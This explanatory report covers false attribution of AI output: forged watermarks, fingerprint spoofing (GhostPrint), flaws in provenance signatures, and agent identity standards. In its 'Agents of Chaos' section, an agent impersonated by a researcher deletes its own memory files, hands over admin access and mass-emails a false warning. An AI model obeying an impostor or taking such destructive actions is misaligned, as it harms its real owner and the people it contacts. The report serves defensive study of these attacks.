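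Such cases are harder to interpret because Gemini checks for the mark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write the answer, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The second answer to The Intercept may have come entirely from that reasoning.

Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, identified a more specific fault in Gemini, which kept repeating its first result when users checked several files in one chat. After checking a real photograph, it reported no watermark in the AI-generated files that followed, and after checking an AI-generated file, it wrongly reported a watermark in real ones. Schenk suspected that the detector worked properly and the chatbot was mixing up its results. On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

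That fault probably doesn't explain what happened to The Intercept, where Gemini gave different answers about the same file.

In October 2026, two weeks after the public launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The politicians denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The denials aren't conclusive, because "edited" is a broad term and a politician may not know what software a member of staff used. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of genuine pictures that the detector judged correctly.

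Some accidental errors are likely at this scale. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the public service had that rate (its real rate may be much lower), a million checks of unmarked pictures would produce about 1,000 false matches.

Errors like these raise the false-positive rate but not the forgery rate, so they need a different remedy. Google can fix a chatbot that mixes up files, but that doesn't address copied marks. Anyone relying on a result should keep the original file, the exact answer and the time of the check, and repeat the check on its own. The Intercept hadn't kept the wording of its first question, which Google repeatedly asked for.

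### Signed image records

A signed record can show where a picture came from without a hidden mark. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), calls these records Content Credentials. They describe how someone made and edited a file, as the technology news site SecurityBrief explains, and Google is extending their use on its Pixel phones.

When a camera takes a picture, its software computes a cryptographic hash of the image and writes a short record, which may include the camera model, the time and the settings. It signs the hash and the record with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which an issuer vouches for that key. A recipient can check the hash, the signature, whether the issuer is trustworthy and whether it has revoked the certificate. Editing software can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one.

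Unlike a watermark in the image noise, a signed record can't be moved to another picture, because the hash wouldn't match. But Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips such records by accident, so a missing record isn't evidence that a picture is fake.

A valid signature shows that a key signed the file, but it doesn't show that the scene was real. If someone photographs a good print of a fake picture, the camera will sign the photo, and the record will be correct about the camera and the time.

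### Nikon's revoked certificates

In 2025, Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera. A photographer soon showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one, could produce a validly signed picture from an image the camera had never taken. An attacker would need the camera but would not have to steal a key or break the cryptography. In September 2025, Nikon suspended the credential service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

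The camera's key had signed such pictures, so their signatures were correct at the source level but misleading at the activity level, since the camera hadn't photographed the scene.

Suppose half of the people who pass off a fake as a Z6III photograph try to get it signed and, because of the flaw, all who try succeed. Half of these fakes then have a valid signature, as do nearly all genuine photographs taken with the feature switched on. The likelihood ratio is only about 2, so the signature hardly helps to separate genuine photographs from fakes.

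Revoking the certificates marked the signatures as unreliable on genuine photographs and fakes alike, so honest photographers lost the support of their signatures. Trusted timestamps can show that a signature is older than a revocation, but they wouldn't have solved this because the flaw also predated the revocation. Software that doesn't check for revoked certificates may also keep accepting the files.

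A manufacturer can reduce the damage from the next such flaw. The camera could sign only images that come directly from its own sensor, and the record could include the shooting mode. If each camera has its own key and certificate, the issuer can revoke a stolen camera's certificate without affecting the other cameras, although a flaw in the shared software still affects them all.

Photographers can protect themselves by keeping the signed original and the other shots from the same scene. If someone adds an AI watermark to a copy to discredit the photo, the copy will no longer match the signed hash, but the original still will. A newspaper can compare the two files and see that they show the same scene. The signature supports the photographer's account that the picture existed before anyone added the watermark, especially if it includes a trusted timestamp from before the copy appeared.

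## Tracing output to one user when the accuser may be dishonest

If someone forges a watermark that identifies only a company, the company can use its engineers, lawyers and secret key to respond. Some watermarks also contain the account number of the customer who requested the text or picture. Forging one of these implicates a single person, who usually has none of those resources, and the accuser may be the company that holds the key.

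### How a watermark names a user

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that runs romance scams. Knowing that a machine wrote the messages helps little, because the victims don't check for watermarks and a banned scammer can move to another platform. If the messages revealed the scammer's account, the AI provider could close it and the police could investigate.

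The obvious method is to number the users in binary and hide the digits in the text. A million users need 20 digits. In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, the provider has two secret keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. For each passage the model writes, the software picks one of the 20 digits at random and watermarks the passage with the key that matches that digit in the user's number. The detector tries all 40 keys and reads the number from the ones that match. Because the choice is random, a text needs nearly 200 passages to have a 99.9% chance of including all 20 digits.

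Several companies can share one system. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024) proposes giving each company its own range of codes to assign to its users, so that one mark identifies both the company and the user.

More users mean more accidental matches, as in a face search. Suppose each user has a random 64-bit code, and the detector names a user if at least 56 bits agree. If an unmarked picture decodes to random bits, it has about a one in 3.6 billion chance of matching any given user, and about a one in 36 chance of matching at least one of 100 million users. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that this happens whenever one mark is used both to detect AI text and to identify the user. The paper proposes embedding a separate mark for each purpose, which greatly reduced false positives in its tests.

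Forgers could use such marks to frame a particular user, as *Warfare* (2023) pointed out for pictures. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, studied watermarks that a neural network adds to finished pictures. To estimate what the mark had changed, their attacker needed one picture marked for the victim and an ordinary watermark-removal tool. That picture revealed much of the victim's hidden code, and more pictures made the forgeries more accurate. Training the watermark to survive editing made the problem worse, because the detector got better at reading faint traces of the code. The researchers' own training method leaves less of the code in those traces.

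### Codes that stop users from framing each other

Marking copies with ordinary account numbers also lets two users frame a third. Suppose users 01 and 10 each get a marked copy of the same film. They compare the copies, find that both digits differ, and mix scenes from the two. The result can carry the number 00 or 11, which belongs to somebody else.

Shaw and Boneh (1994), in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, studied how to assign codes when users may collude like this. A code is frameproof if no group of users, up to a stated size, can produce the code of someone outside the group. Here is a small example:

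| User | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B see that their copies differ in positions 1 and 2, so they can change those. They can't find the mark in position 3, where their copies are the same, so it stays 0. They can make 100, 010, 110 or 000, but not C's code, 001. This relies on the "marking assumption" that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ.

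Frameproof codes don't guarantee that the provider catches anyone. If A and B produce 000, the result differs from each of the three codes in one position, so a provider that accuses the user with the nearest code might pick C. This code also needs one position per user, so a million users would need a million positions.

### Tardos codes

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, solved both problems by making the codes random. A later version works like this:

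1. For each position, the provider secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each user gets a 1 in that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When the provider finds a leaked copy, it compares the copy's code with each user's. A user gains points where the two agree and loses points where they differ, and rare values count for more.
4. The provider accuses every user whose total exceeds a threshold.

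At each position, an innocent user has a 1 with probability p. Where the copy has a 1, a user who also has a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a user who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.1, the gain is 3 and the loss is 1/3, so an innocent user's average change is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. The rule for positions where the copy has a 0 also averages zero for innocent users.

The colluders never saw the innocent user's code, so nothing they do can change that user's average score. But in every position they must use a value that at least one of them has, which raises their combined score. Blayer and Tassa restate the resulting guarantees in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*. The bound on the chance of accusing an innocent user holds however many people collude, but the guarantee of catching at least one colluder holds only up to the group size the provider planned for.

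The required code length is proportional to c² ln(n/ε), where c is the planned number of colluders, n is the number of users and ε is the chance of accusing anyone innocent. Tardos's original constant of proportionality was 100. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2018) works through a case with 25 colluders, a million users and an ε of one in 1,000. The original constant gives a length of about 1.3 million positions, which later improvements reduce to 109,585. The accusation threshold is 2,345 points, about seven standard deviations above an innocent user's average.

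Blayer and Tassa argue that accusing an innocent user is much worse than missing a pirate, who will probably leak again. They suggest that a provider could accept a 75% chance of catching no one after each leak, since it would still catch someone after four leaks on average. This allows a shorter code without raising the risk to innocent users.

### Applying the codes to a language model

Cohen and colleagues replace the user's number with a code of this type. They also prove a version of what Shaw and Boneh had to assume. If several users combine and edit their responses, every digit the detector recovers will, with overwhelming probability, belong to at least one of those users' codes. This is because the software never used the keys for the other digits when it wrote for these users.

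The main drawback is the amount of text required. For two colluders, a million users and the same ε, the improved Tardos code needs up to about 2,000 positions. If each position took one passage of 100 tokens, the provider would need 200,000 tokens, about as much as a long novel. The code that Cohen and colleagues use, which also tolerates missing digits, is longer still. Tracing might work for a scam bot's entire message history, but not for one abusive post. The scheme can still detect that a short text came from the model, but a careful provider would not name a user if too many digits were missing.

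In the proof, attackers see only responses to their own accounts, so it doesn't cover a framer who has collected the victim's published texts, which carry the victim's code. Someone who inserts a few sentences into a long text by the victim could still get the victim blamed for them, as in the "piggyback" forgeries described earlier.

### The provider can sign for anyone

The Tardos bound holds because the colluders don't know the innocent user's code, but the provider knows every code. In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, one secret key contains all the codes and everything needed to embed them, and the marking software takes the user's name as an input. A dishonest employee, or a thief with the key, could enter the victim's name and generate text marked exactly as the victim's own output would be. Even an honest provider can't prove that it didn't do this.

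Keeping the detector private helps protect users' anonymity, but it also prevents the accused from checking the evidence. *SoK* (2024), a review of AI watermarking, warns that if a picture contains a user's ID, anyone with the detector can link an anonymous social media account to that user. *QuantileMark* (2026) therefore lets only the provider read the ID and relies on strong privacy policies to prevent misuse. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) advises against using detection as the only evidence in high-stakes cases, advice that is especially apt when the accuser runs the detector.

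Letting the public check a watermark doesn't stop a dishonest provider from framing a user. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) presents a watermark that anyone can verify but only the provider can embed, which stops outsiders from forging it. *DHMark* (2026) also lets outsiders check a text, using records signed by an issuer, but if the issuer is the provider, it can sign a false record. *CredID* (2024) has a trusted third party supply a seed for each watermark. This makes it harder for a company to act alone, but the company still generates the text itself once it has the seed.

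A provider can commit to its watermark key by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, so that anyone can later check that a revealed key is the same one. Without this commitment, the provider could take a picture that a user drew by hand and search for a key that makes it seem marked. The published false-positive rate would not apply to that key, because the rate assumes that the provider chose the key before seeing the picture. *SoK* recommends commitments for some existing schemes. A commitment doesn't stop a provider from using the committed key to mark something new in a user's name.

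### Two solutions from cryptography

The user has to hold a secret that the provider doesn't know, or the provider could create the evidence itself. In 1996, Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed a way to prevent this, called asymmetric fingerprinting. A seller and a buyer run a protocol together, using a secret that the buyer contributes. The buyer ends up with a marked copy that the seller has never seen. If the seller later finds that copy in circulation, it can recover evidence of the buyer's secret that it couldn't have produced alone, and show that evidence to a judge.

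Hiding a user's marks from the company that supplies the content is easier with films than with chatbots. A film company can prepare the film without knowing which marks a buyer will receive, but an AI provider generates the answer on its own computers, so it has access to the marks. To hide them, the provider would have to choose the words through an encrypted computation with the user's device, which would be slow, or let the device make the final choice between suitable words. Letting the device choose would require giving it the model's token scores, which can help people copy the model or forge its watermark.

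In a group signature scheme, any member of a group can sign a message, and the public can check that some member signed but not which one. A designated tracer can reveal the signer. In 2005, Mihir Bellare, Haixia Shi and Chong Zhang defined what such a scheme should guarantee when members can join over time. Their definition separates the issuer, who admits members, from the tracer, who must give a proof of who signed that anyone can check. It also requires non-frameability, which means that even a dishonest issuer and tracer working together can't produce a valid proof against a member who didn't sign.

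An AI provider that wanted this guarantee would have to let each user generate a private key on their own device. Someone other than the provider would have to confirm which public key belongs to which user, or the provider could register its own key in a user's name. The user's device would then have to sign each response, because if it signed only the request, the provider could answer a harmless question with abusive text and present the signed request as evidence.

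Even then, the signature doesn't show that the user published the response. For the signature to survive editing, the provider would have to hide it in the text with a scheme like Lin and colleagues'. Group signatures are usually longer than ordinary ones, so the text would have to be even longer than that scheme already requires.

| Safeguard | Can other users frame someone? | Can the provider frame someone? |
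|---|---|---|
| Account number in the watermark | Yes, by combining their copies | Yes |
| Tardos code | Rarely, if they have only their own copies | Yes |
| Published commitment to the key | No change | Yes, but only with new content |
| Asymmetric fingerprinting | Depends on the code | No, unless it learns the user's secret |
| Non-frameable group signature | No, unless they steal the user's key | No, unless it steals the user's key |

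For a service that bans spam accounts, a Tardos code or even a plain account number is probably enough, as long as users can appeal. A provider that wants a court to rely on its word against a user should use a method from the last two rows of the table.

### False claims that a model is a copy

Companies also accuse each other of copying models. A developer who suspects a copy can compare model fingerprints, which are characteristic patterns in a model's answers or its weights (internal numbers), but here too the accuser often prepares the evidence.

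In 2024, Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could claim ownership of models that other people had trained independently. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attack used test pictures that many unrelated models misclassify in the same way. The accuser registers the pictures as a fingerprint, and when someone else's model makes the same mistakes, it looks like a copy.

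Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests that compare how two models respond to a set of inputs. Their accuser used unusually easy pictures, which any competent model classifies correctly with high confidence. In a test called ModelDiff, using easy pictures of dogs cut the average distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. Another test, Zest, held up somewhat better. The distance between unrelated models fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 for real copies.

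Their defence, FIT-Print, checks whether a model produces a specific signature, rather than whether two models respond alike. The developer registers the signature, a fixed string of +1s and −1s, and prepares inputs that make the protected model's outputs match it. Easy pictures make models agree, but they don't make them produce a particular string. In the researchers' experiments, FIT-Print blocked every false claim, raised no false alarms about independent models and recognised all the reused ones.

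Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) object in *SELF* that inputs prepared for a particular signature can still work on unrelated models, though this is harder to achieve. Their method compares only the models' weights, so an accuser has no inputs to manipulate. It uses properties that stay the same when a copier reorders or rescales the weights in certain ways. But the verifier needs temporary access to both models' weights, so a company that keeps its model private would have to trust the verifier or be ordered to cooperate.

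Independent models can also match when nobody is cheating. *Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied image models that developers had adapted from large existing ones. It found that fingerprint tests can mistake an independent model for a stolen one if the two learned from similar data, because both pick up the same common features. Holmes tries to exclude those features by building a comparison model that keeps them but loses the features specific to the owner's data. It then checks the suspect model for the owner-specific features.

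### Making one model pass as another

A fingerprint match can also be wrong because someone has trained a different model to imitate the fingerprint. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied a provider that sells access to a strong model but secretly runs a cheaper one. In their method, GhostPrint, the provider gives the cheaper model some inexpensive extra training on the strong model's answers. The provider knew how the fingerprint test worked and what kind of questions it used, but not the exact questions.

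The table shows how often each model passed as the strong one. The "same family" results cover three pairs of models, and the "different family" results cover two.

| Test | Genuine strong model | Weak model, untrained | After GhostPrint, same family | After GhostPrint, different family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 81–92% | 4–12% | 76–95% | 0–6% |
| LLM-idiosyncrasies | 77–99% | 7–29% | 59–71% | 95–97% |
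| Model Equality Testing | 97–100% | 7–43% | 23–60% | 7–33% |

In one pair, the imitation passed LLMmap 95% of the time and the genuine model only 92%, so passing the test didn't distinguish them. Requiring a model to pass several tests helps. Assuming the tests fail independently, a weak model that GhostPrint trained against all three at once had about an 8% to 21% chance of passing them all, compared with 68% to 91% for the genuine model. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to the largest models.

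GhostPrint is designed to overcharge customers, but the same kind of imitation could be used for framing. Someone could run a harmful chatbot that passes fingerprint tests as another company's model. That company would have to show the test was wrong, perhaps without access to the chatbot's weights.

### What dates and independent tests can prevent

Developers can register a dated commitment to their model and its fingerprint with a third party. Registration stops an accuser from studying a rival's model and then inventing a fingerprint that fits it. It also protects a developer who registered first, because the verifier can reject claims based on a later fingerprint. But registration doesn't stop the attacks that Liu, Shao and their colleagues describe, in which the accuser registers a fingerprint early and waits for other people's models to match it.

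If a neutral party chooses the test inputs, the accuser can't pick pictures that suit the claim. This doesn't prevent the accidental matches that Holmes addresses, and it wouldn't have stopped GhostPrint, which didn't need the exact questions.

Some methods, including FIT-Print, work only with inputs that the owner has prepared. The verifier can instead run those inputs on a group of models known to be independent. If the fingerprint matches them too, a match with the suspect is weak evidence. If it matches none of 60, the rate of false matches for similar models is probably below 5%. The group should include models trained on the same kind of data as the suspect, or the test will miss the shared features that worried Zhu and colleagues.

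*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect pictures and models, points out that a neutral party needs evidence it can reproduce, but revealing secret test inputs or keys lets others reuse them. A copier who sees the inputs can train the copy to answer them differently. An owner could therefore register several separate sets of inputs and reveal only one in each dispute.

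## Giving AI agents credentials that others cannot use to impersonate them

An AI agent that shops, posts or sends email leaves its name in other people's records. If somebody else can use that name, their actions will appear in those records as the work of the agent's owner or the company that runs it.

### What an impostor would need

| Credential | What an impostor needs | What a log entry proves |
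|---|---|---|
| Self-declared name | Nothing | Someone sent this name |
| Shared API key | A copy of the key | Someone who had the key made the request |
| Bearer token | A copy of the token before it expires | Someone who had the token made a request that it allowed |
| Signature with a private key | The private key, or a signed request that still works when sent again | Someone used this key to sign the parts of the request that the signature covers |
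| Signature tied to attested software | Control of the approved software, or of the service that approves it | Approved software signed the request |

A program that fetches a web page usually sends a name for itself, which its developer can set to anything. Websites often check the name against the network address the request came from. The draft internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that this check is weak when agents run on rented cloud servers, because little ties a rented address to the company renting it.

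An API key is a password for programs. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that anyone who obtains a key can use it, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If several agents share a key, the log doesn't show which one used it. A bearer token also works for whoever holds it, but the issuer can make it expire quickly and restrict what it allows. Since the agent sends the key or token with each request, staff at the receiving service could copy it too.

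Others can't copy an agent's private key, because the agent sends only signatures made with it. An add-on called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to such a key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

With attested software, a separate service checks what is running before issuing a credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SPIFFE, an industry standard for this, identifies the server or software container but not the AI model inside it, so the operator could swap the model and keep the credential. If a malicious web page tricks a genuine agent into doing something harmful, the agent's signature will still be valid.

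Most agents fall far short of this level. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, and six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. NIST complains that many people give an agent their own password. The log then lists the agent's actions as the user's, and the user has no record to prove otherwise.

### Crawlers under false names

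Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, for example to train AI models. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. If a crawler ignores the file while posing as another company's crawler, that company gets the blame.

DataDome reports 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's crawler Meta-externalagent, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. It says PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, with nearly 2.4% of requests in its name being fake. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

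Academic figures are similar. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) treated requests as probably fake if they came from outside a crawler's main network, defined as one that sent at least 90% of its requests. By this test, 381 of 15,132 requests claiming to be from Baiduspider were suspicious (2.5%), as were 33 of 9,103 claiming to be from Googlebot (0.4%).

The test is rough. It flagged ClaudeBot requests from Google's cloud because nearly all other ClaudeBot requests came from Amazon's, although a company may well use both. It misses any impostor who rents a server in the same cloud as the real crawler. The institution's filters had also blocked some suspicious bots before the researchers could count them.

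Even a 2.4% rate of fake requests can make a complaint about a crawler unreliable, because impostors have more reason to misbehave. Suppose that half of the fake requests break a site's rules, but only 1% of the genuine ones do. Out of 100,000 requests in PerplexityBot's name, 2,400 would be fake. The fake requests would produce 1,200 violations and the genuine ones 976, so about 55% of the violations in the log would come from impostors.

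### What anyone could post on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026. At the end of January, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what it can do, but Moltbook had set no restrictions. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained 1.5 million tokens for agents' accounts. Anyone could use these to post and send private messages as any agent, including the most popular ones.

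Visitors could also edit agents' published posts without a token, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. The first repair didn't prevent this, and Moltbook fixed it about three hours after Wiz made contact. Some private messages contained keys for OpenAI's service, so the leak also let strangers use that service in other people's names.

Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently, and 404 Media covered it in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media tested the access with O'Reilly's permission.

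Wiz doesn't report that anyone used the flaw to frame an agent's owner. But a Moltbook post from before the repair is very weak evidence of who wrote it, since the site's records would look the same whether the agent or an impostor had posted it. That helps owners whose agents did post something offensive as much as it helps the victims of forgery. Gal Nagli of Wiz also told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to tell an agent's post from one by a person posing as an agent, so even without the leak, a post wasn't proof that an AI had written it.

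### An agent that obeyed a false owner

Protecting an agent's credential isn't enough if the agent takes orders from the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and access to files and the chat service Discord.

One agent, Ash, belonged to Chris. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for things that only the owner should get. Ash refused because the account still had the researcher's Discord ID, which doesn't change with the display name. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't access the earlier conversation from there and accepted the researcher as Chris. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings and handed over administrative access.

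In a later experiment, Natalie Shapira impersonated Chris in the same way and falsely told Ash that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. She asked Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and several of them got in touch within minutes. Only an unrelated account suspension stopped it from posting the warning on Moltbook too.

These are single cases, so they can't be used to estimate a forgery rate. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded.

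The email did come from Ash's account, so a signature from Ash would have been valid and would have made matters worse for Chris. In a log that recorded only display names, the order would have appeared to come from Chris. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed Discord ID into the agent's instructions, though this wouldn't help with orders that arrive by email or on another service. Signing important orders with a private key would protect the owner on every service, including email. The agent's log should also store the ID of whoever gave each order, or the owner will have no way to show that someone else gave it.

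### Signing web requests

Web Bot Auth is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), lists protection against impersonation and damage to reputation among its purposes. In Meunier and Major's design:

1. The company behind the agent publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent includes that address in each request. It signs the address, the name of the site it is contacting, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
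3. The site fetches the keys from the address, checks the signature and logs the request under that address. It can store the keys for later requests.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone with one of the published keys signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

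The draft's minimum signature covers the site's name but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who has seen the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. A dishonest company that handles traffic for the site could do this, and the log would attribute the request to the agent. Agents can prevent this by also signing the page address and a hash of the content. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and a hash would slow down the rest. A site can also ask the agent to sign a random number that works only once.

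A careless site can blame the wrong company even if no one has stolen a key. If the site looks up keys by ID alone, it may check a request with one company's key and log it under another company's address. The second company can't detect or stop this, because the site never consults that company's address. The draft therefore requires sites to store each key with the address that published it.

The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The company can take the key down, but each site will keep accepting it until its stored copy expires. In the draft's example, that takes up to a day.

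Signing also doesn't help a company disown an unsigned request, since the company could have left the signature off on purpose. Sites can fix this by no longer attributing unsigned requests to anyone. Meunier and Major say a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

The IETF had planned to submit an authentication standard for approval by the end of April 2026. The history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September, so the draft is still some way from being a standard.

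### A delegated purchase, step by step

Web Bot Auth identifies the company behind an agent, but a shop also needs to know whether a customer gave the agent permission to buy. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending existing login standards to cover this. In their proposal, one token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has delegated a task to the agent.

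Suppose a user wants an agent to buy an ink cartridge for at most £40 from a particular shop by Friday. A careful version could work like this:

1. The user's phone signs a permission with a serial number. It names the agent's public key, the shop, the item, the price limit and the deadline.
2. The shop sends the agent a random number for this order.
3. The agent signs the order, including the item, the price, the delivery address, the permission's serial number and the shop's random number.
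4. The shop checks both signatures and that the agent's key is the one in the permission. It also checks that the order is within the limits, that the deadline hasn't passed, that the user hasn't cancelled the permission, and that nobody has used it already.
5. The shop signs a receipt that contains a hash of the order, and sends it to the user and the agent.

The user keeps the permission and the receipt. The agent's operator keeps the order, the receipt and the instructions the agent received. The shop keeps all three signed records.

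| Accusation | Record that can refute it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| "The user never let an agent buy here" | The signed permission | Someone else used the user's phone or key |
| "The shop made up the order" | The signed order | Someone stole the agent's key |
| "The user agreed to pay £400" | The permission, with its £40 limit | The shop has another permission signed by the user |
| "The agent ordered a printer" | The shop's receipt for a cartridge | The shop has a second order signed by the agent |
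| "The shop took the order after Friday" | An independent timestamp on the order | The only record of the time comes from the shop |

None of these records can show that the user wanted this particular cartridge. If a misleading web page got the agent to order the wrong one for £39, every signature would still be valid. The instructions the operator kept might show which cartridge the user wanted, but the operator could have altered them. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions raised this problem with NIST and asked for records that clearly separate what the human intended from what the agent did.

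Asking the user to approve every step isn't a good solution. NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading, and a signed approval is then weak evidence of what they meant to allow.

The agent's operator holds the agent's key, so it could frame the user, but only for buying one cartridge costing up to £40. This is a good reason to keep permissions narrow, in addition to the risk of the agent making a mistake. If the operator also stores the user's signing key, the limit doesn't prevent framing, because the operator can sign any permission it wants.

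If the agent signed only what Web Bot Auth requires, the signature would be valid for any order sent to that shop, so the shop could use it to frame the user. The agent should therefore sign the whole order when making a purchase. The shop should also get independent proof of which keys the operator was publishing on the day of the purchase. The operator may have replaced them by the time of a dispute, and the shop's own copy wouldn't convince a court that the shop hadn't made up the key.

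If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the shop also needs a record of that step. NIST points to a proposed standard called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the permission from one agent to the next and help ensure that it narrows each time.

Most of the parts for such a system exist, but there is no agreed way to put them together. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asked for public comments on a possible demonstration project. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session, which described the demonstration as planned. NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, as its project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, explains.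 (The page's title has "SI" where the concept paper's title has "AI".)

### Naming a sponsor for every agent

The user in the example had an account with the shop. It is less clear whether an agent should have to reveal whom it acts for to every service it uses.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies selling identity software mostly think an AI agent should have a verified human or organisation as its sponsor. Ramil and colleagues also want to bind each agent to a responsible human, so that owners can't deny what their agents did. Anyone the agent harms can then complain to the named sponsor or sue them. The objection is that a person or small business would have to reveal their identity to every platform their agent uses, and platforms have a record of exploiting such information.

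The register of sponsors is the weak point for framing. Whoever runs it could list an agent under the wrong person. A thief with the agent's key could also act in the sponsor's name, and a rule that stops sponsors from denying their agents' actions would make this harder to contest. If names are public, a framer can easily find an agent whose sponsor people already distrust. But sponsors who can search the register can spot an unfamiliar agent listed under their name before it does damage.

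Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose nearly the opposite. An organisation they call an anchor vets each bot and issues an anonymous credential. The website learns which anchor vouched for the bot but not which bot it is, and it can't link one visit to the next. The website can still limit how many requests each bot makes. Rescorla and Barnes want to stop websites from discriminating against particular bots, and they accept that sites can't use the credential to block a particular bot or audit its behaviour.

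Nobody can use such a credential to frame a particular user, because it doesn't identify one. Sites blame the anchor instead, and may eventually block everyone who uses that anchor because of one customer. The IETF (2026) working group gave this proposal and the signed design 40 minutes each at its July meeting.

### Splitting the knowledge between two agencies

China has built a national system in which services can check that an agent belongs to a verified person without learning who that person is. He and colleagues, who helped build it, describe it in a paper written before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026. They report no measurements from real use.

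The Ministry of Public Security checks the user's identity and face once, then gives the State Information Center (SIC) a reference number but not the user's name. The user's agent then creates a key pair. SIC links the public key to the reference number and issues a credential. When a service requires accountability, the agent uses this credential to prove that it belongs to a verified person, and the service keeps the proof.

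To trace an agent to its user, a legal authority must first compel SIC to hand over the reference number, then compel the ministry to say whose it is. Neither agency can identify the user on its own. Joining the system is voluntary under current law.

He and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Both agencies belong to the same state, and only law and policy stop an authority from misusing its power to compel them. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace. The person traced isn't notified. They concede that a cryptographic design requiring several parties to cooperate to unmask anyone would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint those parties too.

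The paper also claims that nobody can frame an innocent user for something their agent didn't do. This is fair for ordinary services, which can't produce the agent's signature, but weaker for the agencies. SIC keeps the list that links keys to reference numbers, so a dishonest employee who could add an entry could assign a stranger's agent to an innocent user. The split between the agencies makes it harder to target a chosen person, because the employee wouldn't know whose number it was. But the ministry could give the authority a false name, and SIC has no names to check it against. SIC also supplies the software that agents use to prove their status, so users have to trust that the software produces these proofs only for their agents' real actions.

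As with watermarks that name a user, the user needs to hold a secret that the accuser doesn't. Users could be required to sign every link between themselves and an agent with a key that stays on their own device and that they registered in advance with an independent party. A court could then ask for the signature before accepting the agencies' answer. A cryptographic threshold for unmasking wouldn't protect users from false records, because it only prevents records from being opened improperly.

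Some false accusations would still occur even if the agencies were honest. A parent agent can share its key with the agents it creates, so the records can't show which of them acted. Criminals may also pay or coerce people to register agents for them, or use a stolen identity. He et al. expect a black market in verified accounts, as has happened under other real-name systems. The trace would then correctly lead to the registered person, who may have had nothing to do with what the agent did.

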